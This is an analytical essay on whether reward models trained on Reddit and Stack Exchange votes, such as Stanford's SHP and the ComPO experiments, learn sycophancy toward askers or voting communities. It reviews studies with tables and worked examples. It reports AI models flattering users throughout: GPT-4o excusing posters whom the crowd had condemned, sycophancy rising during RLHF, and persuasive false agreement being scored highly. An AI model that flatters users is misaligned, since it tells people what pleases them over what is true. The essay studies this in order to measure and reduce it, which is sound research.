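| askhistorians | 74.8% |
| changemyview | 70.4% |
| askphilosophy | 69.1% |
| askbaking | 67.4% |

These figures can't show why the model prefers an answer. SHP puts all the pairs from any one post into either the training data or the test data, so the model has never seen the test questions. But the voters come from the same communities. If those on r/changemyview reward certain opinions, a model that has learned to favor those opinions will score higher on the test, and the score won't distinguish this sycophancy toward its audience from skill at judging answers.

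### Whether preferences carry over between communities

Stanford advises developers to test a model on the kind of forum it was trained on. It expects a model trained on r/askculinary to do poorly on r/askcarguys, though the dataset card gives no figures for this. One possible reason is that car enthusiasts value different things in an answer than cooks do, in which case tailoring its scores to the audience would help a reward model predict votes. Another is that a model trained only on cooking advice may have learned too little about what makes a good answer on car repair.

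In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic about Stack Exchange, concluding that preferences carry over between topics. The researchers, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 vote-based pairs from different sources, then tested each copy on pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared. The copy trained on the whole of Stack Exchange matched people's preferences 62.8 percent of the time, and the copy trained only on the mathematics site did so 62.9 percent of the time. The two were also close on most other benchmarks.

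Both findings could be correct. Wang and colleagues mostly tested whether votes predict preferences between chatbot answers, while Stanford's warning is about predicting one forum's votes from another's. Stack Exchange sites also share a format and strict moderation, so their voters may agree more about what makes a good answer than Reddit's do.

The copy trained on Reddit reached only 55.1 percent, not far above guessing. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers built the pairs. They used any two answers with different net votes and, unlike SHP, had no timing rule, so an earlier comment could win because more people had seen it.

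### The limitations its makers state

Stanford cautions that the preferred comment in SHP isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments cite no sources, though r/askhistorians is an exception. It also warns that, because of herding, models trained on SHP may not predict what people would prefer if they voted independently. The dataset is meant to capture helpfulness, so it has too little toxic content to teach a model what is harmful. Some discriminatory language may remain even though Stanford chose well-moderated forums.

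On the SteamSHP cards, the group adds that, according to earlier work by Anthropic, models optimized for human preference can be "obsequious, at the expense of the truth". None of these cautions covers answers that win by matching a community's beliefs, but the caution about facts is compatible with that possibility. If the preferred answer can be less accurate, voters are responding to something besides accuracy, which could be agreement with their beliefs.

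### SHP-2 and who uses vote data now

Stanford NLP uploaded the *SHP-2* data in July 2023. It has 4.8 million pairs, more than 12 times as many as SHP, from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites.

SHP-2 is a better place to look for audience-tailoring because its subreddits include both r/vegetarian and r/keto, a forum for a low-carbohydrate diet that often includes a lot of meat. Their members might well vote differently on whether red meat is unhealthy, so a model could learn to favor a different answer for each. SHP-2 also accepts Stack Exchange answers with negative scores, which SHP excluded, on the assumption that voters there mark answers down more for being wrong than for being toxic. It keeps SHP's minimum score of 2 for Reddit, where votes against dissent are the bigger concern.

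Developers were training models on votes before SHP existed. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers at Anthropic prepared 1.1 million pairs from Reddit and 5.8 million from Stack Exchange. In each Reddit pair, they labeled the comment with more upvotes as better. They trained the model on these pairs first, then on a smaller set of preferences.

The Qwen team did the same on a larger scale, with 15 million pairs and models of up to 72 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned a reward model on the company's own preference data and used it in their internal RLHF. On most of the company's own tests, the resulting language model scored about 4 to 8 points higher than one trained without the forum votes. This is direct evidence that votes have helped shape a major developer's reward model, though these votes came from Stack Exchange, which the team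 chose over Reddit and Quora because it gave the best results. They also counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as an extra upvote.

More training on votes made the Qwen team's models better at spotting flawed answers and made the larger ones better at recognizing correct answers too. It did not steadily improve their predictions of subjective preferences. The team adjusted for length and formatting but acknowledges that other influences, such as cultural tendencies, are hard to capture.

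Researchers still use Reddit votes partly because they have few public alternatives. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and many new teams rely on AI feedback instead. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses SHP and HH-RLHF to evaluate a method for adjusting rewards. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats upvotes on r/Jokes and r/WritingPrompts as those communities' judgments. For jokes and stories, a community's taste is a large part of what researchers want to measure, so a model that learns it isn't necessarily sycophantic.

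Using the same votes for training and evaluation could hide sycophancy. Stanford NLP offers SteamSHP for both purposes, so a developer could train a language model on SHP's votes and then use SteamSHP to evaluate the result. If agreeing with a forum's members earns votes, the language model could learn to echo them, and SteamSHP could give it higher scores for doing so.

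## Agreement with the asker: ratings by users compared with votes by other readers

Most of what researchers know about agreement in preference data comes from ratings of chatbot answers, usually by the users themselves or by workers who imagine themselves in the user's place. Reddit's voters are mostly bystanders, so they may care less about whether an answer flatters the asker and more about whether it repeats their own beliefs.

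### Ratings by users and their stand-ins

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature and turns the sum into a probability with the same sigmoid function that reward models use. Using only these 23 labels, the regression predicted the raters' choices in 71.3 percent of new pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

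No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped a response win. The analysis estimates each feature's effect with the others held equal, so it doesn't directly show whether raters preferred agreement or truth when the user was wrong.

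Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined those cases separately. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, a public platform where users vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, which was designed to study diverse values and has annotators from five countries choose among four responses. They kept the examples in which the user made at least one claim. A language model judged whether each claim was valid and scored each response for agreeability, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation.

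The table shows how often the preferred response was more or less agreeable than the alternative. The margin is the first figure minus the third, in percentage points.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

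With ties excluded, the more agreeable response won about 59 percent of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent in Community Alignment. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 59 percent win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36 points. This preference is modest, and some of it is justified because users are often right.

The margins for particular kinds of claim show how much depends on the dataset:

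| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters favored agreement more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Chatbot Arena is a serious exception, because its voters favored agreement with invalid moral claims by 23.4 points, more than they favored agreement with valid factual claims.

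One possible reason is the rater's role. A Chatbot Arena voter may pick whichever answer they personally like, whereas Community Alignment's setup may prompt annotators to think more about values. But the datasets also differ in their questions. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and many more users who seem hostile to disagreement, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who is judging. Community Alignment's annotators also didn't always resist agreement. Among those in the United States, the margin for invalid factual claims was +10.1 points, though this is based on only 375 comparisons.

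Users' attitudes to disagreement mattered too. When a Chatbot Arena user made a valid claim, voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 21.8 points if the user seemed hostile to disagreement and by 13.4 if they seemed receptive. When a receptive user made an invalid claim, voters preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. One would expect this pattern if the users who don't want to hear disagreement are also the ones voting.

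Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted clear failures. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred response wrongly agreed with the user in 10.9 percent of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 8.8 percent. This gap of about 2 points is similar to the one in HH-RLHF, while the gap in Community Alignment is close to zero. Voters reacted more strongly to the opposite failure, in which a response strongly challenges a user who is right. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred response did this in 2.2 percent of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 6.3 percent. A reward model could therefore learn to avoid challenging users partly because raters penalize mistaken challenges.

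The rates depend on which language model does the grading. The main grader flagged 42.1 percent of responses for wrongful agreement, while another flagged 30.6 percent. But the overall margin was positive in every dataset with all three graders.

Agreement can also be subtler than endorsing a claim. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, or protecting a person's desired self-image too much. They measured whether responses emotionally validate the user, avoid direct guidance, or accept the user's framing without question. They compared preferred and rejected responses on these measures, using 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets and 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF.

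| Behavior | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant but small, and those in framing are not significant. The measure also doesn't show that the extra validation was unwarranted, since someone who is grieving may need reassurance more than a correction.

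In the audits, raters who are users, or who stand in for them, tend to prefer responses that agree with the asker, but the audits reach different conclusions about how often that preference is a mistake. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments in which people rated sycophantic models as higher in quality and trusted them more.

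### A preference model trained on such ratings

A slight lean in the labels doesn't necessarily make a model trained on them more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested this with the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. That preference model had been trained partly on the HH-RLHF data they analyzed. They sampled up to 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, then had the preference model pick the best one.

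As the number of sampled responses increased, the one the preference model scored highest became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, repetition of such mistakes increased, as did biased feedback, in which a model praises a text more when the user says they like it. The same preference model could reduce one kind of sycophancy under best-of-N sampling and increase it under reinforcement learning. The researchers left the reason for future work.

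The researchers also made a less sycophantic version of the preference model without retraining it. They inserted a user request for truthful answers, and an assistant reply acknowledging it, before the conversation being scored. Best-of-N sampling with this version consistently gave less sycophantic responses than sampling with the original. The original therefore still scored some sycophantic responses above more truthful ones, even where selecting by its scores reduced sycophancy overall.

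Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so preference training can't have been the only cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that sycophancy is mostly in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. They prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive response that agreed with the user. They selected the agreeing response from 4,096 samples to make it as strong as possible. The Claude 2 preference model scored it above the bare correction 95 percent of the time. The model usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45 percent of the time.

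The researchers then asked five crowdworkers to choose between the agreeing response and the explained correction for each misconception. The workers had not written the prompts, did not stand in for the user who held the misconception, and couldn't look anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize.

These crowdworkers are closer to Reddit's voters than the raters in HH-RLHF are, because they were judging a reply to someone else. They had no pride to protect, but a well-written falsehood could still persuade them. A reward model trained on their choices might learn to favor agreement with the user even though no rater wanted to please that user. On a forum where most members already believe the misconception, voters would presumably be even more likely to prefer the persuasive false response.

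### When other readers judge the asker

When a reply criticizes the asker's conduct, Reddit voters aren't the ones being criticized, and some may identify with the other person in the asker's story. They can therefore upvote a reply that the asker would never have chosen.

This happens often on r/AmITheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters reply with verdicts such as YTA ("You're the Asshole") or NTA ("Not the Asshole"), and researchers usually treat the verdict in the top-voted comment as the community's. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts whose verdict was YTA and compared each post's top-voted comment with answers from 11 language models.

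One poster wanted payment for emotional labor after spending a week helping with a sibling. The human commenter answered YTA ("you're the asshole") and told the poster to imagine how hard it must be for the parents. GPT-4o replied that feeling upset about not being paid was understandable. Across the 2,000 posts, the models validated the poster 50 percentage points more often than the human commenters did, avoided direct guidance 57 points more often, and accepted the poster's framing 34 points more often.

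The gap was similar for general requests for advice, which the researchers collected from earlier studies comparing human and model answers:

| Behavior | Human answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 22% | 72% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 21% | 84% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 60% | 88% |

These comparisons show that people writing for other readers can be much blunter than chatbots. They don't isolate the effect of votes, because the human and model answers differ in many other ways. For example, chatbots have a polite house style, and commenters on r/AmITheAsshole are expected to give a verdict.

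Cheng and colleagues picked these 2,000 posts because the community had condemned the poster, so the posts can't show how often it condemns posters in general. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Social Sycophancy*, an earlier version of the study, that the subreddit disproportionately finds posters not at fault. Its voters may therefore side with the asker most of the time.

Testing a model only on posters the crowd condemned can also make it look more lenient than it is. Suppose the crowd condemns 300 of 1,000 posters and a model also condemns 300, but only 200 posters are in both groups. The test would show the model excusing 100 of the 300 posters the crowd condemned, or a third. It would leave out the 100 posters the model condemned but the crowd cleared, so it wouldn't show that the model condemns as many people as the crowd does.

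The earlier version avoided this problem by testing eight models on 2,000 posters the crowd had condemned and 2,000 it had cleared. When the models could answer only YTA or NTA, they excused 44 percent of the condemned posters and condemned 25 percent of the cleared ones. On average, they condemned about 40 percent of all the posters, compared with the crowd's 50 percent. The models leaned toward the asker, but in many of their disagreements with the crowd, they condemned someone it had cleared.

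Models varied greatly. GPT-4o excused 52 percent of the posters the crowd had condemned and condemned only 5 percent of those it had cleared. Gemini 1.5 Flash excused 18 percent and condemned 47 percent, which made it harsher than the crowd overall. Training a chatbot therefore does not inevitably make it lenient toward the user. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tested open models such as Qwen3-8B and found that, before they applied their remedy, the models sided with the user in 75.0 percent of conflicts where the crowd had blamed the user.

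A model might also disagree with Reddit because it has different moral standards. To check this, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which the crowd had cleared the poster and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other person's point of view. When one side is clearly at fault, a model with consistent standards should clear at most one of the two narrators. On average, the 11 models answered NTA to both in 48 percent of pairs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini each did so in 15 percent.

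The crowd never voted on the rewritten posts. Cheng and colleagues assume that people would endorse only one side, but readers who heard only the other person's account might excuse that person too. Voters on ordinary posts also usually hear one side, so they could favor the asker without meaning to flatter, just because the asker chose which facts to include.

Readers willing to criticize the asker can still be biased. In the earlier version of the study, when the subreddit had judged a poster to be at fault, models were more likely to agree if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to excuse the poster if it mentioned a husband or boyfriend. The researchers say this exaggerates a pattern already in the subreddit's verdicts. A reward model trained on those votes might learn to flatter askers less, but it might also learn the community's assumptions about who is usually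 to blame.

There is some evidence that human answers like these can reduce flattery when developers use them as a guide. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train Llama-3-8B on pairs of model responses to advice questions, r/AmITheAsshole posts that readers had condemned, and statements containing doubtful assumptions. They marked the less validating response as preferred when the human answer had not validated the poster, and the more validating one when it had. The doubtful statements had no human answers, so for these they always preferred the response that didn't affirm the speaker.

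Before training, the model validated condemned posters 58 points more often than the human comments did. Afterward, on posts it had not seen in training, it did so 3 points less often. A similar attempt to make it question users' framing had little success. The experiment used human answers to label model responses rather than training directly on votes, and the condemned posts tilted the examples toward criticism. But it shows that examples of how other people respond can remove a model's tendency to validate the user.

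None of this evidence is about Stanford SHP, which does not include r/AmITheAsshole. The closest equivalents in SHP are probably r/legaladvice and r/askhr, where someone describing a dispute may learn that the other side is right. Even there, most askers want to know what to do next, and a reply can help them without judging their conduct.

### The rule on r/changemyview

The rules of r/changemyview, one of the forums in SHP, require each direct reply to a post to challenge at least one aspect of the asker's opinion or ask a clarifying question. Moderators can remove direct replies that only agree.

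About a tenth of SHP's pairs come from r/changemyview, where direct replies, the only kind SHP uses, are supposed to challenge the asker. These pairs don't necessarily train a reward model against flattery, because the model learns from the difference between two answers. If both challenge the asker, the pair can show which challenge voters liked better, but not whether they would have preferred a challenge to an endorsement.

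Suppose someone posts that their city should not raise its minimum wage. One reply argues that workers can't afford rent, and another that better-paid staff stay longer and save employers money. If the first gets 90 votes and the second gets 30, voters may have preferred its evidence, or they may care more about workers than employers. Since both replies contradict the asker, we can't tell from this result whether voters care if a reply agrees with the asker.

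In some pairs, the replies differ in how far they challenge the asker. The rule permits one reply to attack the whole opinion and another to concede most of it and dispute a detail. These pairs could teach a reward model whether voters prefer a full challenge or a partial one, but they exclude the most flattering reply, which says that the asker is completely right.

The rule also affects agreement with the community. When an asker posts an opinion that most members reject, every challenge partly agrees with them. When most members share the asker's opinion, every direct reply has to argue against it, and voters must choose the best argument against their own side. Votes on posts where most members agree with the asker could be evidence of whether members reward good reasoning against their own views, though members might instead reward the weakest challenge to those views.

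### Two kinds of agreement in one reward

A simple formula shows why it is hard to work out whom voters are agreeing with. Suppose the reward for an answer is

r = q + a·A + b·C.

Here q is the answer's quality. A is 1 if the answer agrees with the asker and 0 otherwise, and C is defined the same way for agreement with the community. The weights a and b are the points an answer gains for agreeing with the asker and with the community, respectively. A reward model with a large a has the asker-directed habit, and one with a large b has the audience-tailored habit.

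For example, members of a progressive forum might believe that a higher minimum wage wouldn't cost jobs. An asker who shares that belief gets two equally good answers, "no, it wouldn't" and "yes, it would". The first agrees with both the asker and the community, so its reward is a + b points higher. If "no" wins 73 percent of such comparisons, the gap is one point, so a + b = 1.

That result fits a crowd that cares only about pleasing the asker (a = 1, b = 0), a crowd that cares only about its own beliefs (a = 0, b = 1), or any mixture in which a and b add up to one. More comparisons of the same kind would measure the sum more precisely but wouldn't show how it divides between a and b. The table shows how often "no", the forum's favored answer, would win with three pairs of weights.

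| Weights | Asker agrees with forum | Asker states no opinion | Asker disagrees with forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 50% |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |

All three rows are the same when the asker agrees with the forum and differ only for other askers. Neutral questions help because neither answer can agree with an opinion the asker doesn't have, which leaves only the community's influence. But the questions have to be contested, since cooks' preferred method of cleaning raspberries, for example, reveals little about their politics.

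Askers who disagree with the forum give the clearest contrast, but SHP probably contains few of them. If the true weights are 0.6 for the asker and 0.4 for the community, the forum's answer wins 45 percent of comparisons when the asker disagrees, compared with 55 percent if the weights are reversed. Researchers would need about 400 such comparisons to measure the win rate to within 5 points. If only one comparison in 20 came from a dissenting asker, they would need about 8,000 comparisons in total on questions where the forum has a clear opinion.

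If most askers are right, the answers that agree with them will usually be better, so a reward model could learn to reward agreement instead of correctness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly warn that raters in their own datasets may have good reasons to favor agreement with valid claims, but that a model trained on those choices could learn to reward agreement more broadly.

Training on ambiguous data still produces one particular way of scoring answers. Many training methods favor small weights. In this example, of the pairs that add up to one, 0.5 and 0.5 has the smallest sum of squares. The model would then give half a point for agreeing with the asker, even if the voters cared only about their own beliefs. Real reward models are neural networks without two separate weights, and they may instead rely on whichever pattern is easier to detect. That could be agreement with the asker,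 whose opinion is often written in the post, whereas the community's has to be inferred.

Some forums record the asker's judgment separately from other readers' votes. On Stack Exchange, an asker can accept an answer, and on r/changemyview they can award a "delta" to a reply that changed their mind. Researchers could compare those choices with the votes on the same answers. If askers chose answers that agreed with them more often than voters did, that would suggest that much of the preference for agreement comes from askers. Because voters tend to favor an answer once the asker has accepted it, the comparison should use only votes cast before the asker's choice.

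### How an assistant's user could inherit the community's weight

In a conversation with an assistant, other readers don't vote on the answers. The reward model scores a possible answer to a user's message. If it has learned to favor answers that suit an audience, the user may be the only clue to who that audience is.

Suppose the voters on a set of forums care only about their own beliefs, so a = 0 and b = 1. The reward model's input shows the asker's opinion but not the forum. If 90 percent of askers share their forum's view, the answer that agrees with the asker usually agrees with the voters too. It wins 73 percent of comparisons when the asker and forum agree and 27 percent when they don't, or about 68 percent overall. A model fitted to those votes scores the answer that agrees with the asker 0.78 points higher, even though no voter gave any weight to the asker's opinion.

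| Askers who share their forum's view | How often the answer agreeing with the asker wins | Its learned advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68% | +0.78 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 41% | −0.37 |

If a user then tells an assistant that a higher minimum wage wouldn't reduce employment, the reward model scores agreement higher because it has learned from the first row that the audience probably shares this opinion. The user can't tell the result from ordinary flattery.

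The last row shows that votes could also train a reward model to contradict askers, if askers usually hold opinions that the forum rejects. r/AmITheAsshole might have this effect if its voters condemned most posters, but they don't seem to. The result depends on which forums supply the training data and how often askers there express an opinion that voters share.

The effect could be weak in SHP, because nearly half its pairs are about food, engineering or natural science, and many askers just want to know how to do something. The reward model may also learn to distinguish forum posts from conversations with an assistant, so what it learned from Reddit might not fully carry over to those conversations. Where a post's topic or wording reveals the forum, the model can learn the community's preferences without using the asker's opinion as a proxy for them.

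SteamSHP is poorly suited to testing whether reward models learn flattery from community votes, because its training data included HH-RLHF as well as SHP. Raters in HH-RLHF favored responses that agreed with the user. If SteamSHP rewarded agreement with users, that tendency could have come from those raters, from Reddit's voters or from both. A cleaner test would compare a reward model trained only on SHP with one trained only on HH-RLHF.

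To choose a remedy, developers would need to know why a model flatters its users. If the problem is that users reward flattery, asking other people to judge the answers could help. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried a version of this. They used a language model to simulate the other people affected by a user's conflict, and trained the model to prefer responses that none of those people would reject. Its rate of endorsing users whom the Reddit crowd had blamed fell from 75.0 to 34.1 percent. But if a model flatters its user because its training treated users as representative of a crowd, adding bystanders from the same crowd won't fix the problem.

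A message from a user who disagrees with their own community could help show whose agreement a reward model rewards. Suppose someone writes, "Everyone on my vegetarian forum thinks red meat is unhealthy, but I don't." A model that rewards agreement with the asker should favor an answer that defends red meat, while one that rewards agreement with the community should favor an answer that criticizes it. If the message says only "I don't think red meat is unhealthy", both models could favor the answer that defends red meat.

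## What models learn when told which community voted

A post's wording can reveal which forum it came from, so adding the forum's name to a reward model's input helps only when the wording doesn't make the forum clear.

### What a reward model predicts without the name

The training penalty is lowest when the model's prediction matches how often answer A really beat answer B among pairs that look alike to it. If those pairs come from several communities, the best prediction is an average of each community's preference, weighted by how likely the text makes that community:

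P(A beats B | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(A beats B | x, c)

Here x is all the text the model receives, c is a community, and Σ_c means adding up over all the communities.

Suppose "no, a higher minimum wage wouldn't cost jobs" beats "yes, it would" in 80 percent of comparisons on a progressive forum and 30 percent on a conservative one. If the text makes it 90 percent likely that the votes came from the progressive forum, the predicted chance that "no" wins is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. If the text makes that only 10 percent likely, the predicted chance is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35, so the model favors "yes."

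| Chance that the post is from the progressive forum | Predicted chance that "no" wins | Reward gap in favor of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | +1.10 |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 35% | −0.62 |

A model with the forum's name in its input could go further, to +1.39 on the progressive forum and −0.85 on the conservative one.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that when people judge answers to their own prompts, the prompts carry information about them. Medical experts, for example, may ask about niche topics and also prefer technical answers. On Reddit, a question can also carry information about the voters, since they chose the same forum as the asker.

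When the text gives no clue about which community voted, the model has to use one ranking for everyone. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input. It proves that a Bradley-Terry model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, which is each answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

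This ranking can differ from what most voters want. Suppose 60 percent of the votes come from people who rank the answers "yes", "it depends", "no", and 40 percent from people who rank them "it depends", "no", "yes". "Yes" beats each of the other answers 60 percent of the time. "It depends" beats "yes" only 40 percent of the time but always beats "no", so its average win rate is 70 percent, compared with 60 percent for "yes", and the model ranks it first. Pooling communities can therefore favor a careful answer that few people dislike. Such an answer may do less well on Reddit, where voters tend to mark down hedged answers.

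Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that ratings of the answer depend on something missing from the input. They tested the model on HH-RLHF, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected the conflict without being given the raters' instructions. The same method might flag answers that one forum would like and another would reject.

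### ComPO: adding the subreddit's name

*COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest published experiment. Its method, community preference optimization (ComPO), puts the subreddit's name before the question during training, so a model can learn different preferences for different communities.

Kumar and colleagues built ComPRed, a dataset of about 1.4 million training pairs from 187 subreddits. It uses SHP's timing rule and includes only pairs in which the winner scored at least twice as much as the loser. SHP's makers favored forums for factual questions, while Kumar and colleagues looked for communities that discuss similar topics but differ in values or norms. ComPRed therefore includes r/AskALiberal and r/Conservative, r/prochoice and r/prolife, and r/childfree and r/Parenting.

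They first trained reward models from the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, some with the subreddit's name in the input and some without it. The table shows how often each version picked the comment that voters preferred.

| Group | Subreddits | Training pairs | Accuracy without name | Accuracy with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 706,981 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| Politics | 63 | 242,485 | 63.4% | 64.2% |
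| Finance | 11 | 232,306 | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Science | 71 | 160,854 | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| History | 5 | 28,645 | 64.1% | 65.2% |

The gains are small. The 0.8-point gain in politics amounts to about 51 of the 6,431 test pairs. The 1.1-point gain in history amounts to about eight of 714, which could easily be chance. Six of SHP's subreddits are also in ComPRed, and five of those are in the science group, where the community's name made almost no difference.

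The researchers then trained a separate set of language models for each group. They trained some only to imitate the preferred comments (SFT) and others also on the preference pairs (DPO). They trained each kind both with and without the subreddit's name. ComPO is the DPO version with the name. GPT-4 compared the models' answers and predicted which would get more upvotes in that subreddit.

Adding the subreddit's name to SFT alone made little difference except in history, where that version won 55.2 percent of comparisons. Adding it to DPO helped in every group. The researchers also compared ComPO's answers under the correct name with its answers under the name of a random subreddit from the same group.

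| Group | ComPO's win rate against DPO without the name | Win rate of a random name against the correct name |
|---|---|---|
| History | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Finance | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 46.1% |

The drop with random community names shows that ComPO uses the name and doesn't just write better answers in general, but not that the name changes the opinions in those answers. The politics group includes forums for particular countries and candidates, so a random name could make the model answer a question about British politics as if the asker were Canadian.

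Random names can also produce combinations of name and question that were absent from a model's training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this problem on a version of HH-RLHF with added labels, using reward models that were told whether to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. When each objective always came with its own type of prompt in training, accuracy fell to just below 55 percent on prompts paired with the other objective. Training on more mixed combinations helped. A ComPO model trained on a forum's name only alongside that forum's usual questions may likewise do badly on other questions, even if it has learned the members' opinions.

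GPT-4's choices also may not reliably predict real votes. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) asked a later version, GPT-4o, to pick the higher-scoring of two real comments. It was right only 57.9 percent of the time, on average, across 45 subreddits. A model that relies mainly on a subreddit's reputation to judge answers might reward those that fit a stereotype of the subreddit's members.

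Kumar and colleagues therefore also recruited Reddit users who resembled the members of eight subreddits, such as conservatives for r/Conservative, and asked them which answer would get more upvotes. About 58 percent of these annotators used the subreddit at least occasionally. The researchers asked those new to it to spend 5 to 10 minutes reading posts and looking at their scores.

The annotators chose ComPO's answer in 46.5 percent of judgments, chose the DPO model's in 37.1 percent, and rated the rest as ties. The gap was widest on r/Conservative, at 50.6 percent to 27.6 percent, and also clear on r/AskWomen, at 51.1 percent to 36.7 percent. Results were mixed on the history subreddits, even though GPT-4 had favored ComPO most strongly there.

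The r/Conservative result rests on 29 questions with three judgments each. Annotators preferred ComPO in 44 judgments and the alternative in 24, with 19 ties. Agreement between annotators was modest. Some of ComPO's lead may come from basic fluency, since annotators flagged 14.2 percent of its answers as gibberish or repetitive, compared with 18.8 percent for the DPO model.

### Why the name adds so little accuracy

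The small gains in the reward models' accuracy have two main possible explanations. Communities may mostly vote alike, so knowing which one voted hardly matters. Or they may vote differently, but the models can already infer the community from the text, so the name adds little.

In the minimum wage example, suppose the text makes it 90 percent likely that the comment comes from the progressive forum. A model that isn't told the forum's name picks "no" and is right 75 percent of the time. With the name, it can pick "no" on the progressive forum and "yes" on the conservative one, which raises its accuracy to 79 percent. If the text gave no clue and the forums were equally likely, the name would raise accuracy from 55 to 75 percent. If the text identified the forum with certainty, the name would add nothing, even though the communities disagree just as much in all three cases.

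Accuracy can also miss differences between communities. If "no" won 80 percent of comparisons on one forum and 60 percent on another, a model would pick "no" on both, whether or not it was told which forum voted. But the correct reward gaps would be 1.39 and 0.41, a difference that could affect a language model trained on the scores.

Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to test how well the subreddit can be guessed from the post. The table gives its F1 score for several subreddits. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the classifier finds most of a subreddit's posts and rarely mistakes other posts for them.

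| Subreddit | F1 score |
|---|---|
| childfree | 96 |
| ukpolitics | 82 |
| AskWomen | 72 |
| prochoice | 72 |
| AskALiberal | 44 |
| prolife | 34 |
| Conservative | 31 |

Questions from r/childfree are easy to recognize, but those from r/Conservative are not. This fits the human ratings, in which the community's name helped most on r/Conservative.

The researchers also found that ComPO's advantage shrinks slightly when the subreddit is easier to guess. The regression coefficient on the log of the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct subreddit was −0.0234 (p = 0.004). If ComPO won 58 percent of comparisons when that probability was 1 percent, the regression implies that it would still win about 55 percent when the probability was 99 percent. How easily the subreddit can be guessed therefore explains only a little of the variation in when the name helps.

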